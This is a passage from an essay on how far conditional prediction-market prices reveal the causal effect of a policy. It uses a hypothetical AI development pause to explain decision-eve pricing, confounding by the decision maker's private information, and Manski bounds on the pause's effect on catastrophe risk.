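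Wolfers and Zitzewitz proposed this method for party nominees, using a scandal instead of a lottery. The method assumes that the choice of judges affects AI incidents only through this ruling. It also magnifies errors, since a mistake of 1 cent in either price changes the estimate by 2 points.

### Prices on the eve of a decision

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains his timing remedy, which is to use prices from just before the decision. This requires no lottery or extra conditions, but it fails if the decision makers have relevant information that traders lack, such as a lab's private test results.

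Dynomight imagines another such case, in which a company has a terrible chief executive and a new billionaire owner. The owner is rumoured to hate the chief executive so much that he plans to dismiss him and then ruin the company out of spite. Even if traders bet on the share price two years after a dismissal next month, the dismissal will look disastrous because it would confirm the rumour.

### Bounds without assumptions

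An official who accepts none of these assumptions can still use the prices to put bounds on the risk. Governments pause in 21.5% of the worlds in the example, and a catastrophe follows in 21.4% of those, or 4.6% of all worlds. Nobody can observe what a pause would have done in the other 78.5%. The risk if a pause were imposed everywhere could therefore be anywhere from 4.6%, if none of those other worlds would then have a catastrophe, to 83.1%, if all of them would. The same reasoning puts the risk without a pause between 8.1% and 29.6%.

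The effect of a pause therefore lies between a reduction of 25 points and an increase of 75. Economists often call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. For a yes-or-no choice and a yes-or-no outcome, the range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so the bounds alone can never show whether a policy helps.

The range narrows considerably if we assume that the worlds where governments pause would be at least as dangerous as the others under either policy. The risk would then be at most 21.4% if a pause were imposed in every world, and at least 10.4% if a pause were prevented in every world. The effect of a pause therefore lies between a reduction of 25 points and an increase of 11.1 points. The upper limit is the gap between the two market prices, so under this assumption that gap is the worst case for a pause rather than the best estimate of its effect.

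If governments instead pause mainly in safer worlds, perhaps because investment in AI has collapsed and a pause would disrupt little, a pause must raise the risk by at least 11.1 points. The same two prices can therefore set either an upper or a lower limit on the harm from a pause, and to tell which, an official has to know why governments would pause.
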